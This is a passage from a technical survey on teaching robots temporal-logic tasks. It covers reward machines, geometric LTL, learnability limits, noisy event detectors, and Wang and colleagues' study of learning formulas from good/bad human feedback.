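In the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues track a run by "progression". After each step, they rewrite the formula so that it contains only what the agent still has to do, and this remaining formula serves as the agent's memory. If q is true now, the agent has finished p U q. If only p is true, p U q carries over to the next step. Similarly, when the robot reaches the table, F (table ∧ F fridge) becomes F fridge.

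This doesn't work for the patrol. After every step, the remaining formula is equivalent to the original one, because there are always infinitely many visits left. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid such tasks by using only formulas that a finite run can satisfy, and their agent gets a reward of 1 when it satisfies a formula.

The patrol needs an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. Two states are enough:

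| State | Event that changes it | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Heading for the table | Robot is at the table | Heading for the fridge |
| Heading for the fridge | Robot is at the fridge | Heading for the table |

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. A run satisfies the patrol formula exactly when the automaton keeps switching states forever. This requires the robot to visit both objects infinitely often, and a robot that does so will always reach the one that triggers the next switch.

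The learner's state is now a pair (s, u), where s is the robot's cell and u is the state of the automaton. Let L(s′) be the list of propositions that are true in the new cell, and δ the automaton's switching rule. The probability of the next pair is:

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to earlier steps, so the task is Markov again. With the table on the left, the fridge on the right and ten tries on each leg, the trainer's feedback for moving right from the middle cell no longer cancels out:

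| What the learner records | Feedback for moving right | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Middle cell | Ten of +1, ten of −1 | (10 − 10) / 20 = 0 |
| Middle cell, heading for the fridge | Ten of +1 | +1 |
| Middle cell, heading for the table | Ten of −1 | −1 |

TAMER, COACH or Advise could learn from the last two rows. The automaton also needs only one bit of memory, whereas Wang and colleagues gave TAMER and COACH a growing record of visits. To build the automaton, though, someone must already know the formula.

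### Reward machines

A designer can turn the automaton into a reward machine by attaching rewards to it, and then no trainer is needed. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of states, including a starting state and possibly some final ones, with a rule for changing state and a rule for giving reward. Both rules can depend on the machine's current state and on what has just happened. An ordinary programmed reward is a reward machine with a single state.

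For the patrol, the machine could give a reward of 1 for each switch and 0 otherwise. If the table and the fridge are four moves apart and γ is 0.9, moving right from the middle cell is worth about 2.62 when the robot is heading for the fridge and 2.12 when it is heading for the table. The designer doesn't have to consider the middle cell, because the learner works out these values from the reward for switching.

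#### Learning about every stage at once

A reinforcement-learning agent normally sees only the rewards it receives, not the function that produces them. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that somebody programmed that function, so there is little reason to hide it from the agent. If the function is written as a reward machine and the agent has access to it, the agent can work out what each step would have earned in every one of the machine's states.

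Suppose the robot is heading for the fridge but moves onto the table and receives a reward of 0. If it had been heading for the table, the same move would have earned 1 and changed the reward machine's state. The agent learns from both versions of the move, so one step improves its behaviour on both parts of the task. This is valid because the machine's state doesn't affect how the robot moves around the grid.

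Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). It requires an algorithm that can learn about one policy while following another, such as Q-learning, and at each step it makes one update for every machine state instead of a single update. With a table of values for every state and action, CRM still converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

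They also tested a hierarchical method, HRM, which learns a separate policy for each change of machine state and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy is trained to complete its own stage as fast as possible, without accounting for later stages.

In one of their experiments, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, had to patrol back and forth between two points as many times as it could in 1,000 steps. It received a reward of 1,000 for each lap, minus a small penalty for using large forces. The figures for CRM and HRM are averages over 20 runs.

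| Method | Result at the end of training |
|---|---|
| DDPG with CRM | 9 laps |
| HRM | About 6 laps |
| DDPG with the machine's state as an extra input | No better than random, even after 30 million steps |

The third method failed even though the automaton's state gave it all the memory it needed. Adding that state makes a patrol possible to learn, but the reward is still hard to find because a robot that moves its joints at random almost never completes a lap. With HRM, the robot found the reward but ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while with CRM it learned to slow down before turning.

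CRM's advantage depends on the agent accidentally doing something useful for another stage. In a second task, the robot had to run past four markers to a fifth, and only the fifth earned a reward. HRM did best, finishing in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable.

The machine can also supply frequent bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. In one example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for fetching a coffee and delivering it to an office, and γ is 0.9. It also receives a bonus of 0.1 for every idle step while it is holding the coffee. Delivering the coffee is still better than idling, even though the repeated bonus looks like a positive circuit. Idling forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, whereas the step that completes the delivery is worth 2, with 1 from the task reward and 1 from the bonus. The bonuses helped CRM and Q-learning in grid worlds but not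 in continuous tasks.

All these experiments assume that the designer wrote the right machine and that the agent detects every event correctly. Under those conditions, the experiments are good evidence that showing the agent how a task is organised makes it learn faster.

### Operators that expire

The patrol's reward machine and formula have slightly different objectives. The reward machine gives a higher return for faster laps, whereas a patrol at any pace satisfies the formula. To follow the formula exactly, the agent would have to maximise the probability of satisfying it.

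In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) justify such an objective by noting that the right reward values depend on the environment. In a grid version of their example, the robot has two routes to the table. On the first, it is certain to brush against the chair once. The second is clear, but with probability p the robot slips and gets stuck against the chair forever. If the task is to reach the table without touching the chair, the second route is better for any p below 1.

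Suppose that γ is 0.8 and a designer gives +1 for reaching the table and −r for each step spent touching the chair. Counting from the first possible contact, the discounted number of such steps is 1 on the first route and p / (1 − 0.8) = 5p on the second. If p is 0.1, the second route's number is 0.5, which is lower than the first's, and any r above 0.16 leads to the right choice. If p is 0.3, the second route's number is 1.5, so raising r increases the first route's advantage, and no penalty leads to the right choice. The formula ¬chair U table leads to the right choice for both values of p, because its automaton records whether the robot has already touched the chair and a second contact makes no difference.

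#### Why "always" takes forever to learn

Maximising the probability of satisfying a formula can be difficult because a tiny change in the chance of failure at each step can change that probability from 1 to 0. Suppose a robot has to stay on a mat forever, and at every step its chosen way of standing still has a probability ε of making it slip off. The probability of satisfying G mat is 1 if ε is 0, but 0 if ε is even slightly higher, because the robot will eventually slip.

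The robot therefore has to determine whether either way of standing still is perfectly safe before it can choose between them. If ε is one in a million, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 steps without slipping, so doing so is almost no evidence that ε is 0. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials is always enough to distinguish it from 0.

Littman and colleagues' solution is geometric LTL (GLTL), in which every temporal operator has a small probability μ of expiring at each step. The robot succeeds if "always" expires before it slips, and fails if "eventually" or "until" expires before it reaches its goal. When μ is 0.01, an operator lasts 100 steps on average.

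Let W be the probability that the robot on the mat succeeds. At each step, the operator either expires or continues, and if it continues, the robot has to avoid slipping:

W = μ + (1 − μ)(1 − ε)W

W = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ε)

| Chance of slipping per step, ε | Probability of satisfying plain "always" | The same with μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 |
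| 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 |

A small error in the estimate of ε now causes only a small error in W. About 30,000 steps without a slip are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 0.0001, in which case W is at least 0.99.

Expiry works much like discounting, with 1 − μ in place of γ, and it brings back some of the trade-offs that the formula was supposed to remove. With μ at 0.01, a detour of ten extra steps multiplies the chance of success by 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. A robot with the task ¬chair U table should therefore accept a nearly 10 per cent risk of touching the chair to save ten steps. If μ is 0.001, it should accept only about 1 per cent. The designer needs some idea of how long the task will take to choose μ, so the specification isn't fully independent of the environment.

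Littman and colleagues tested GLTL on grids with 25 cells. One task was to reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and to go to a green cell after reaching red:

(¬blue U red) ∧ F (red ∧ F green)

Combining the grid with the expiring formula gave 98 states. On a grid with a wall of blue cells, the best policy took the robot around the wall to red and then straight through the wall to green, because "until" forbids blue only before the robot reaches red. If the designer wanted the robot to avoid blue throughout, the formula is wrong, and more training would not correct the robot's behavior.

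### What a finite number of trials can guarantee

The difficulty extends beyond "always". Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that it affects every formula for which no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is satisfied. F table is one example, since a robot that hasn't reached the table after a million steps may still do so.

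Yang and colleagues use a standard criterion for successful learning, "probably approximately correct". In any environment, and for any error ε and failure probability δ the user chooses, the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of trials it needs may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They show that algorithms can meet this criterion only for formulas such as "be at the table within 20 steps".

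The proof uses pairs of nearly identical worlds. In the simplest, an agent has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a permanent dead end with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The two worlds differ only in which action is which. An agent that has seen nothing happen has to guess, so in at least one of the worlds it will be wrong at least half the time. The probability of seeing nothing in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ or more. To keep the chance of failure below δ, the agent therefore needs:

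½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, so N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

With δ at 0.1, this comes to at least 16 trials if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Because the agent doesn't know p, it can never tell whether it has run enough trials. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on this problem with p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

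The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so it doesn't mean that LTL tasks are usually hard to learn. On a grid where every move succeeds, a robot can learn F table easily. An algorithm can also give a guarantee if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in advance, or if the task has a deadline. Yang and colleagues conjecture that some relaxed versions of LTL are learnable too, and they leave GLTL-like languages to future work. Littman and colleagues argue that GLTL is learnable, but they support this with examples rather than a general proof.

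In these two worlds, a human trainer who knows which action leads to the goal could tell the agent with a single "NICE MOVE", however small p is.

### Tasks that rewards or formulas describe badly

A reward for the current state and action can fail to express a task for reasons other than history dependence. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. For each type, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward function of this kind.

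Their smallest example has two states with two actions each. It can be pictured as a patrol robot that takes either the tiled or the carpeted corridor on the way out, and again on the way back. To limit wear, the owner allows it to use the carpet on one leg but not both, so three of its four policies are acceptable. If a reward function makes these three equally good, switching from tile to carpet on either leg must leave the total reward unchanged. Using the carpet on both legs then earns the same total, so the reward function can't make the forbidden policy worse than the others.

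This result depends on requiring the acceptable policies to be equally good. If their values may differ, a small penalty for each use of the carpet ranks the forbidden policy last. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward function for a given task and environment, or determine that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this work to multi-objective, risk-sensitive and modal tasks.

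Reward machines can express many more tasks, but they have a fixed number of states. A machine can track a patrol that changes direction after every third lap because it only has to count to three. Deep COACH's network could not track this patrol. A reward machine cannot check that the robot has visited the fridge and the table equally often over a run of any length, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that such tasks need an external memory, and *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) builds on reward machines to handle counting.

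Formulas have another weakness, because a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. A robot that makes one lap a year satisfies the patrol formula as fully as one that makes a lap every minute. If the owner adds G ¬chair, a robot that brushes the chair once has failed completely and has no reason to continue patrolling. "Keep the noise down" and "don't scuff the walls more than necessary" are hard to write as formulas without inventing thresholds. Littman and colleagues acknowledge that rewards work well when time, money or energy can measure everything that matters, but they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful price on scuffing a wall. A reward machine can combine the two approaches, as in the HalfCheetah task, which included both laps and a penalty for force. Trainers can express degree directly in their feedback.

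### Knowing when the robot is at the table

Every method in this section relies on a labelling function, the L in the formula for paired states, to determine which propositions are true. On the grid, it only looks up the robot's cell. For a robot in a kitchen, it might use a camera and an image classifier, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

Such errors do more damage here than a trainer's wrong click does in TAMER, because one click affects the labels for only a few recent steps. If the fridge detector has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step, the chance of at least one during a 30-step walk to the fridge is 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent. A false alarm makes the automaton switch too early, and the robot turns back. On a patrol, the robot recovers on the next lap, but in a one-off task it may finish having skipped a stage.

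*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It gives one pyrite cell a 60 per cent chance of containing gold, so if it treats anything above 50 per cent as true, it will dig there and set off for the depot without any gold.

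Tracking a probability instead of a yes or no can also fail. If the robot digs in the same cell three times and treats each dig as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises from 0.6 to 0.84 and then to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94. The belief should stay at 0.6, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, however often the robot digs there. Li and colleagues instead estimate the reward machine's state directly from the whole history, which takes into account that repeated errors are correlated. Their agents can work without correct labels after training, but they still need the true rewards during training.

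Reinforcement learning can make detector errors worse, because the agent will seek them out if they lead to reward. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports that simpler methods tended to exploit errors in their own models, which led to failed tasks and unsafe behaviour. For example, if a patrol robot's reward depends on a faulty detector, the robot could learn to stand wherever the detector mistakes a cupboard for the fridge.

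#### Learning the machine from unreliable detectors

In the work described so far, the designer supplies the machine. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, present Prob-IRM, a method that learns the machine as well, using noisy detectors. It first converts each sensor reading into a probability that the event really happened. This matters most for rare events. If a sensor is right 95 per cent of the time and the event occurs at 2 per cent of steps, then the probability that the event has happened when the sensor fires is only:

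0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.28

Prob-IRM then searches for a machine that explains which runs reached the goal, which ended in failure and which were unfinished. It uses a logic-learning program that gives each candidate a score and prefers the lowest:

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties for the runs it does not explain

The search gives more weight to clear runs than to doubtful ones. Suppose a machine of length 6 fails to explain one doubtful run, with a penalty of 2, while a machine of length 12 explains every run. The search picks the shorter machine because its length plus penalty is 8, compared with 12 for the longer one. This keeps the method from adding a stage to the task because of one probable sensor error. The agent practises with the current machine and learns a new one whenever the current machine probably doesn't explain a run's outcome.

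Across tasks with different levels of noise, Prob-IRM did about as well as methods that had a handwritten machine, even though it had to discover the stages of the task from unreliable evidence. It did better than an agent whose neural network had to learn what to remember. But it still needed to know whether each run had reached the goal, which a person would have to judge if the environment did not report it. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) takes a related approach to learning formulas, allowing for a few errors in the recorded sequence of events.

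Both methods still require someone to choose the propositions. No formula or machine can specify that the robot should avoid the chair if the designer has not included a detector for it. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) formally establishes when a given way of linking propositions to a robot's sensors is sufficient to express a task.

Someone also has to write the formula, unless the agent can learn it. Toro Icarte and colleagues (2018) make no strong claim about how easily people without technical training could do this, and they contrast their approach with the positive and negative feedback that such people usually give. The owner of a patrol robot may easily see that the robot has turned back too soon, but may find it much harder to choose between F (table ∧ F fridge) and G (F table ∧ F fridge).

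## Teaching a logical formula by good/bad feedback: the 2020 study

Someone who can't write a temporal-logic formula may still be able to pick one out by rating a robot's moves. Wang and colleagues built a robot that keeps a list of candidate formulas and computes how it would behave under each one. It uses the trainer's clicks on "NICE MOVE" and "BAD MOVE" to find the formula the trainer has in mind. If the final task, which Wang and colleagues call the mission, is too complicated to be on the first list, the trainer works up to it through simpler lessons.

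Like SABL, the robot treats a click as information about the task. It expects the trainer to click "NICE MOVE" if the best policy for the trainer's formula could make that move, and "BAD MOVE" otherwise. It can calculate the best policy for any candidate formula before it gets any feedback, because the designers gave it an accurate model of the grid. The formulas' temporal operators expire, as in GLTL, but with a probability of only 0.00001 per step, which is just enough to make a shorter route better than a longer one.

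### Choosing between candidate formulas

The robot builds its candidate formulas with 17 templates, which are rules for making a new formula from known ones. The simplest templates turn a statement X into F X ("eventually X") or G X ("always X"), or combine two statements X and Y into X U Y ("X until Y"). If the robot starts with the four objects on the grid and their negations, such as table and ¬table, these eight statements give 8 formulas with F, 8 with G and 8 × 7 = 56 with U, for a total of 72.

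Let L be the set of candidates that best fit the feedback so far, and let cₐ be the number of them for which a is a best move. The robot chooses:

a = argminₐ |cₐ − |L| / 2|

The candidates are most evenly divided on this move, so either click will count against about half of them. If every click halved the list, seven clicks would be enough to reduce 72 candidates to one.

Suppose one row of the grid contains the table, the chair, the robot, an empty cell and the fridge, in that order. The trainer wants the robot to reach the table without touching the chair, and four candidates are left.

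| Candidate | Best moves from the robot's cell |
|---|---|
| F table | Left |
| ¬chair U table | Up, down |
| F fridge | Right |
| G ¬chair | Up, down, right, stay |

Moving up, down or right is a best move for two of the four candidates, so the robot chooses one of these. Suppose it moves right and the trainer clicks "BAD MOVE". F fridge and G ¬chair each get a strike, because the trainer should have approved the move under either formula. From the new cell, F table allows only a move left, while ¬chair U table also allows up and down, since the robot can start its detour now or later. The robot moves up, the trainer approves, and F table gets a strike. Two clicks have identified the formula as ¬chair U table, and the robot can now use it to choose moves in cells where it has had no feedback.

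Counting strikes lets the robot recover from an occasional wrong click. If the trainer had clicked "BAD MOVE" by mistake at the end, the right formula, ¬chair U table, would have got the strike and F table would have taken the lead. But the robot keeps counting strikes for every candidate, so further correct clicks would put the right formula back in the lead.

When the trainer tries to end a lesson, the robot checks whether two or more candidates are tied for the fewest strikes. If so, it asks for more training from a new position. If a tie remains after ten such restarts, it keeps two of the tied candidates, chosen at random.

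The robot chooses moves to gain information, so many of them will look wrong while it is learning. Trainers who see no improvement may give up, which Deep COACH's designers also worried about. The published rule also doesn't make the robot behave well once only one candidate formula is left. Every move is then a best move for either one candidate or none, and these tie under the rule because one and zero are equally far from one half. Unless the robot breaks ties by choosing the formula's best moves, the trainer can't see what it has learned.

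### Teaching the patrol in four lessons

At the end of each lesson, the robot adds what it has learned to its list of known formulas, then applies the templates to the longer list. The patrol between the table and the fridge takes four lessons:

| Lesson | Template | Formula learned |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the table | X becomes F X | F table |
| Go to the fridge | X becomes F X | F fridge |
| Go to the table, then to the fridge | F x and Y become F (x ∧ Y) | F (table ∧ F fridge) |
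| Keep doing this | X becomes G X | G F (table ∧ F fridge) |

This was also the most common series of lessons among the people who taught the patrol in Wang and colleagues' second user study. The last formula is written differently from G (F table ∧ F fridge), but exactly the same infinite runs satisfy both.

Each candidate formula has its own memory of the run, so the patrol no longer produces contradictory feedback, and nobody has to decide in advance which past events the robot should remember. Suppose the trainer approves of moving right from the middle cell on the way to the fridge but disapproves of it on the way back. Both clicks fit the patrol formula, so it gets no strikes. The second click is a strike against F fridge, because that formula allows any move once the robot has been to the fridge.

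The trainer still has to judge the part of the run where the two formulas require different moves. A single trip and an endless patrol require the same moves until the robot first reaches the fridge. After that, a robot that only had to make one trip may make any move, whereas a patrolling robot should go back to the table. If the trainer ends the fourth lesson at the fridge, none of the clicks in that lesson can distinguish the two formulas.

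The doctoral thesis *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020) gives the formulas a slightly different meaning that suits repeated trips. To check G F (table ∧ F fridge), the robot follows one trip to its end before it starts checking the next, so it needs to track only the current trip. The change also makes "always" less strict in some formulas. In G (a ∧ F b), for instance, a has to be true only when a new check begins.

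#### Why some formulas cannot be lessons

Each lesson must include a move for the trainer to judge. Feedback can't teach the statement "table" on its own, because it is true or false before the robot moves. The same problem affects table ∧ F fridge, the inner part of the third formula, because its first half concerns only the present moment. So Wang and colleagues require every lesson to be temporal, meaning that each basic statement in its formula lies inside an "eventually", "always" or "until". Instead of "table", the trainer teaches F table, and the template extracts "table" from it.

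They prove that a trainer can build any temporal formula in this way without teaching a lesson that fails the requirement. The extra operators at most double the formula's size. The list of candidates stays manageable because the robot keeps at most two formulas from each lesson. A robot that starts with eight statements has at most 14 statements and formulas by the fourth lesson. The templates for "eventually", "always" and "until" apply to all 14, while those for "not", "and" and "or" apply only to the temporal formulas, which make up at most six of the 14. Together, the six templates give up to 246 candidates.

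### How many mistakes the proof allows

To show that the robot can learn from a trainer who makes mistakes, Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler procedure that tests one candidate formula at a time. The robot follows the candidate for m steps, where m is large enough that following any wrong candidate leads the robot to make at least one wrong move. It repeats the test and counts how often the trainer disapproves.

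Suppose the trainer makes at most n mistakes. A correct candidate can then get no more than n strikes. A wrong candidate deserves at least one strike in every test, but mistakes can hide n of them. With 2n + 1 tests, it still gets at least n + 1 strikes, which is more than a correct candidate can get. The number of interactions needed is therefore:

(2n + 1) × m for each candidate

If m is 10 and the trainer makes up to 5 mistakes, this is 11 × 10 = 110 moves per candidate, or 7,920 for all 72. The actual algorithm needs far fewer, because each click counts for or against many candidates at once.

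The same calculation limits the error rate that the proof can tolerate:

n / ((2n + 1) × m) < 1 / (2m)

| Steps needed to expose a wrong candidate, m | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |

If the table and the fridge are four moves apart, the robot needs at least five steps to tell a single trip from a patrol, even if it starts at the table. With five steps, the proof covers error rates below 10 per cent. People in the second user study gave the wrong feedback 32.7 per cent of the time, which is too high for the guarantee to apply at any m of 2 or more.

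The proof allows for the worst case, in which every mistake falls on the one step that would have exposed a wrong formula, so learning can still succeed when 32.7 per cent of clicks are mistaken. If mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, the right formula gets a strike on 32.7 per cent of the clicks that separate it from a given wrong one, and the wrong one gets a strike on the other 67.3 per cent. The probability that the right formula has fewer strikes is about 0.80 after five such clicks and about 0.92 after 15. The robot has many wrong formulas to rule out, so it needs more clicks than this, but the right formula eventually has the fewest strikes.

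The argument fails if people make the same mistake repeatedly. A trainer who has misunderstood the task, or has a different one in mind, will give consistent evidence for the wrong formula, and more feedback will only add to that evidence.

### The comparison with TAMER and COACH

Wang and colleagues compared their learner with TAMER and COACH on the 5×5 grid, using two simulated trainers. One never made mistakes, and the other gave the wrong click at random 32.7 per cent of the time, to match the human error rate. Each learner had ten rounds of training with each trainer. A round ended when the robot had completed three episodes in a row without a wrong move.

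The four basic tasks were to move around without touching the chair (G ¬chair), go directly to the table (F table), reach the charger without touching the table first (¬table U charger), and start at the fridge and stay there (G fridge). TAMER and COACH learned all four but needed so much more feedback than the study's method that Wang and colleagues plotted the amounts on a logarithmic scale. The difference was larger when the trainer made mistakes.

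The study then tested the learners on five missions, including the patrol. The new learner learned all five, one lesson at a time, while TAMER and COACH learned none. However, the learners had very different starting points, so the result is not a clear victory for the new one.

| | New learner | TAMER and COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of each move | Known from the start | Not used |
| Memory | Built into each candidate formula | Order in which the robot had visited the objects |
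| Possible tasks | Formulas made with the templates | No list of possible tasks |
| Lessons before a mission | Yes | None described |

Neither the new learner nor TAMER and COACH needed lessons for the basic tasks, but the new learner's first list already included all four target formulas. It had to pick one of perhaps a few dozen formulas, while TAMER and COACH had to learn how to act in each situation. If their record listed only the first visit to each object, there were 65 possible orders, including incomplete ones. With 25 cells, that gives up to 1,625 states and 8,125 pairs of state and move. Wang and colleagues don't say how much TAMER and COACH could generalise between these states. If TAMER and COACH stored a separate entry for each state, they could need thousands of clicks just to try every move once in every state.

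This also explains why random mistakes hurt the older methods more. The new learner adds up evidence from every cell, so a wrong click in one place matters little if the trainer is right elsewhere. The older methods keep a separate entry for each state, so they need enough correct clicks in each one to outweigh the mistakes there.

The mission results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe no lessons for TAMER or COACH, although MacGlashan and colleagues' TurtleBot had learned with COACH to alternate between a ball and a cylinder when the trainer taught the parts separately. The extra memory also suited the patrol poorly. A list of first visits stops changing once the robot has visited every object, so it can't show which leg the robot is on. A list of every visit does show the leg, but it grows with every lap.

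A fairer test would give all the learners the same lessons and a more suitable memory. Recording only the last object visited, with "none yet" as a fifth value, would give 25 × 5 = 125 states. TAMER or COACH could then learn the patrol if the robot passed no other object on the way, though they might still need many more clicks.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that a learner needs less feedback when it chooses from a short list of formulas that includes the right one. It doesn't show whether TAMER and COACH failed the missions because of how they use feedback, the memory they had or the missing lessons. No human participant trained TAMER or COACH in this study, so the comparison depends entirely on simulated trainers.

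### Training single tasks

In the first user study, 20 people from Mechanical Turk each taught the four basic tasks in random order. They chose where the robot started and could pick it up and move it to another cell at any time. They ended training when they thought the robot had learned the task.

To score a learned formula, Wang and colleagues ran its policy 20 times from each of the 25 cells and calculated the fraction of moves that an error-free trainer of the intended task would approve. If two formulas remained, they used the lower score. A pair of random formulas scored 0.16 on average. Wang reports that 63 of the 80 training rounds, or 79 per cent, reached at least 0.9.

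The main exception was "start at the fridge and stay there". Participants could put the robot anywhere, and some put it away from the fridge and then approved when it moved closer. The formula for this task, G fridge, requires the robot to be at the fridge at every step, including the first, so a robot that starts anywhere else fails whatever it does next. The participants' feedback made sense for teaching the robot to end up at the fridge, so it supported "go to the fridge" instead. The simulation had avoided this problem by always starting the robot at the fridge for this task.

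People who succeeded at three or four of the tasks, with a score of at least 0.9, had picked up and moved the robot 21 times on average, compared with 9 times for the others. Moving the robot can help because some tasks look the same from one starting cell but different from another. For example, "go to the charger" and "go to the charger without touching the table" call for the same moves from most cells, and differ only when the table is in the way. However, more careful trainers may have both moved the robot more and clicked more accurately, so the moves may not explain the whole difference.

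For the next study, the designers gave this job to the robot. If the trainer tried to finish while too many candidate formulas were left, the robot moved to a new cell that would help distinguish them. It could choose such a cell without having the right formula because it could identify where the remaining candidates disagreed.

### Training missions through lessons

The second study tested whether people could also plan the lessons. Another 20 participants saw an example and then taught three missions each, chosen at random from the five in the simulation. They wrote their lessons in English and could revise the plan after each one. The robot didn't read these descriptions and learned only from the clicks. The templates allow at least one short series of lessons for each mission:

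| Mission | Formula | Possible lessons before the mission itself |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the table, then go to the charger and stay there | F (table ∧ F G charger) | F table; F charger; F (table ∧ F charger) |
| Go to the charger without touching the chair or the table | ¬(chair ∨ table) U charger | G ¬chair; G ¬table; G (¬chair ∧ ¬table); F charger |
| Go to the table, then to the fridge | F (table ∧ F fridge) | F table; F fridge |
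| Go to the charger, then to the chair, without running into the table on the way | ¬table U (charger ∧ F chair) | ¬table U charger; F chair |
| Patrol between the table and the fridge | G F (table ∧ F fridge) | F table; F fridge; F (table ∧ F fridge) |

For every mission, more than 60 per cent of the participants who taught it reached a score of 0.9. According to Wang, 90 per cent of training sessions reached at least 0.7, and scores fell as missions needed more operators. The easiest mission was going to the table and then to the fridge, which 11 of 12 participants taught successfully.

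The failures show how much the lesson plan matters. The one person who failed to teach the table-then-fridge mission never taught "go to the fridge", so the robot had no F fridge to put inside the larger formula, and the mission never appeared on its list. In the charger-then-chair mission, 7 of 8 participants scored at least 0.8. The eighth taught "go to the table" and "go to the charger", then went straight to the mission. Neither lesson supplied the prohibition on touching the table or the trip to the chair, so one more template couldn't produce the formula, however accurately the participant clicked in the last lesson.

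A trainer can discover such a gap only by noticing that the robot isn't learning. Two participants noticed, revised their lessons, and then completed the mission. An interface that showed which formulas the robot was considering could make the gap easier to find, but the trainer would have to read the formulas.

The templates also suited the missions. Wang and colleagues based them partly on what people in a pilot study seemed to expect, and added a few specialised ones. One turns "go to the table, then to the charger" directly into the version in which the robot stays at the charger. Another adds a second destination to an "until" formula, which is the last step of the charger-then-chair mission. Trainers could teach these formulas without the specialised templates, but the series of lessons would be different and sometimes less obvious. Success rates may therefore be lower for missions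 that the designers haven't anticipated.

#### Can people plan the lessons?

Wang and colleagues call a lesson plan sufficient if the templates can build the mission from it, and minimal if it also contains no unnecessary lessons. They found that 63.4 per cent of the plans were sufficient and 50.1 per cent were minimal. Although everyone had seen an example, more than a third of the plans left out something the robot needed.

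Two earlier studies in Wang's thesis suggest that people understand the general idea but benefit from help. In one, 20 people described how they would teach a home robot but did not train one. For a patrol between a bedroom door and window, one person's lessons were going to the door, going to the window, and then doing both repeatedly. Another person suggested that the robot should "learn the geography of the home". On average, participants listed 1.2 lessons per mission that the researchers could not interpret as trainable.

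In the other study, 20 people chose lessons from a prepared list and learned after each choice whether the robot was ready for that lesson. They made 7.6 choices per mission, compared with 21.3 for a program that chose at random, although 3.0 of the 7.6 were mistaken or unnecessary. In their fifth mission, they made 1.55 fewer unnecessary choices than in their first (p < 0.05). People can therefore improve quickly when they get feedback on their plans, which participants who trained the actual robot didn't get.

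*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm that breaks a written task specification into training stages and puts the earlier parts of a sequence before the later ones. One of its test tasks is a two-lap patrol on a 5×5 grid. The trainer doesn't have to plan the stages, but someone who gives good/bad feedback because they can't write a specification can't use this method.

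#### What the error rate measures

Participants made 14,505 clicks in the second study, about 246 for each of the 59 missions, and Wang and colleagues counted 4,739 of the clicks as errors. Despite these errors, the robot often learned something close to the mission. In 25 of the missions, it scored higher on the final task than on at least one of the lessons leading up to it.

Wang and colleagues translated each participant's English description into a formula and counted every click that disagreed with the formula as an error, which gave the rate of 32.7 per cent. In those cases, the participant may have pressed the wrong button, judged the move badly, or had something slightly different in mind.

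This could easily happen in the charger-then-chair mission. In the English description, the robot must not run into the table "along the way", which most people would probably take to mean the whole journey. But the formula ¬table U (charger ∧ F chair) forbids touching the table only until the robot reaches the charger. A participant who clicked "BAD MOVE" when the robot crossed the table on its way from the charger to the chair would have been following the English instructions, but the click would count as an error if that was the shortest route.

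Policy-dependent feedback could have the same effect. If someone approves of a clumsy move because it is better than the robot's last attempt, that approval counts against the correct formula. These mistakes aren't independent, so the calculation for random errors doesn't apply to them. Learning from real people may therefore be harder than learning in the simulation with random errors, even at the same error rate.

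### What a score of 0.9 can hide

The similarity score weights every move equally, which is a problem when one move matters more than the others. Wang and colleagues report a score of 0.98 for a robot that learned to reach the charger without touching the table, although the trainer wanted it only to reach the charger. They explain that the two formulas lead to almost the same action everywhere.

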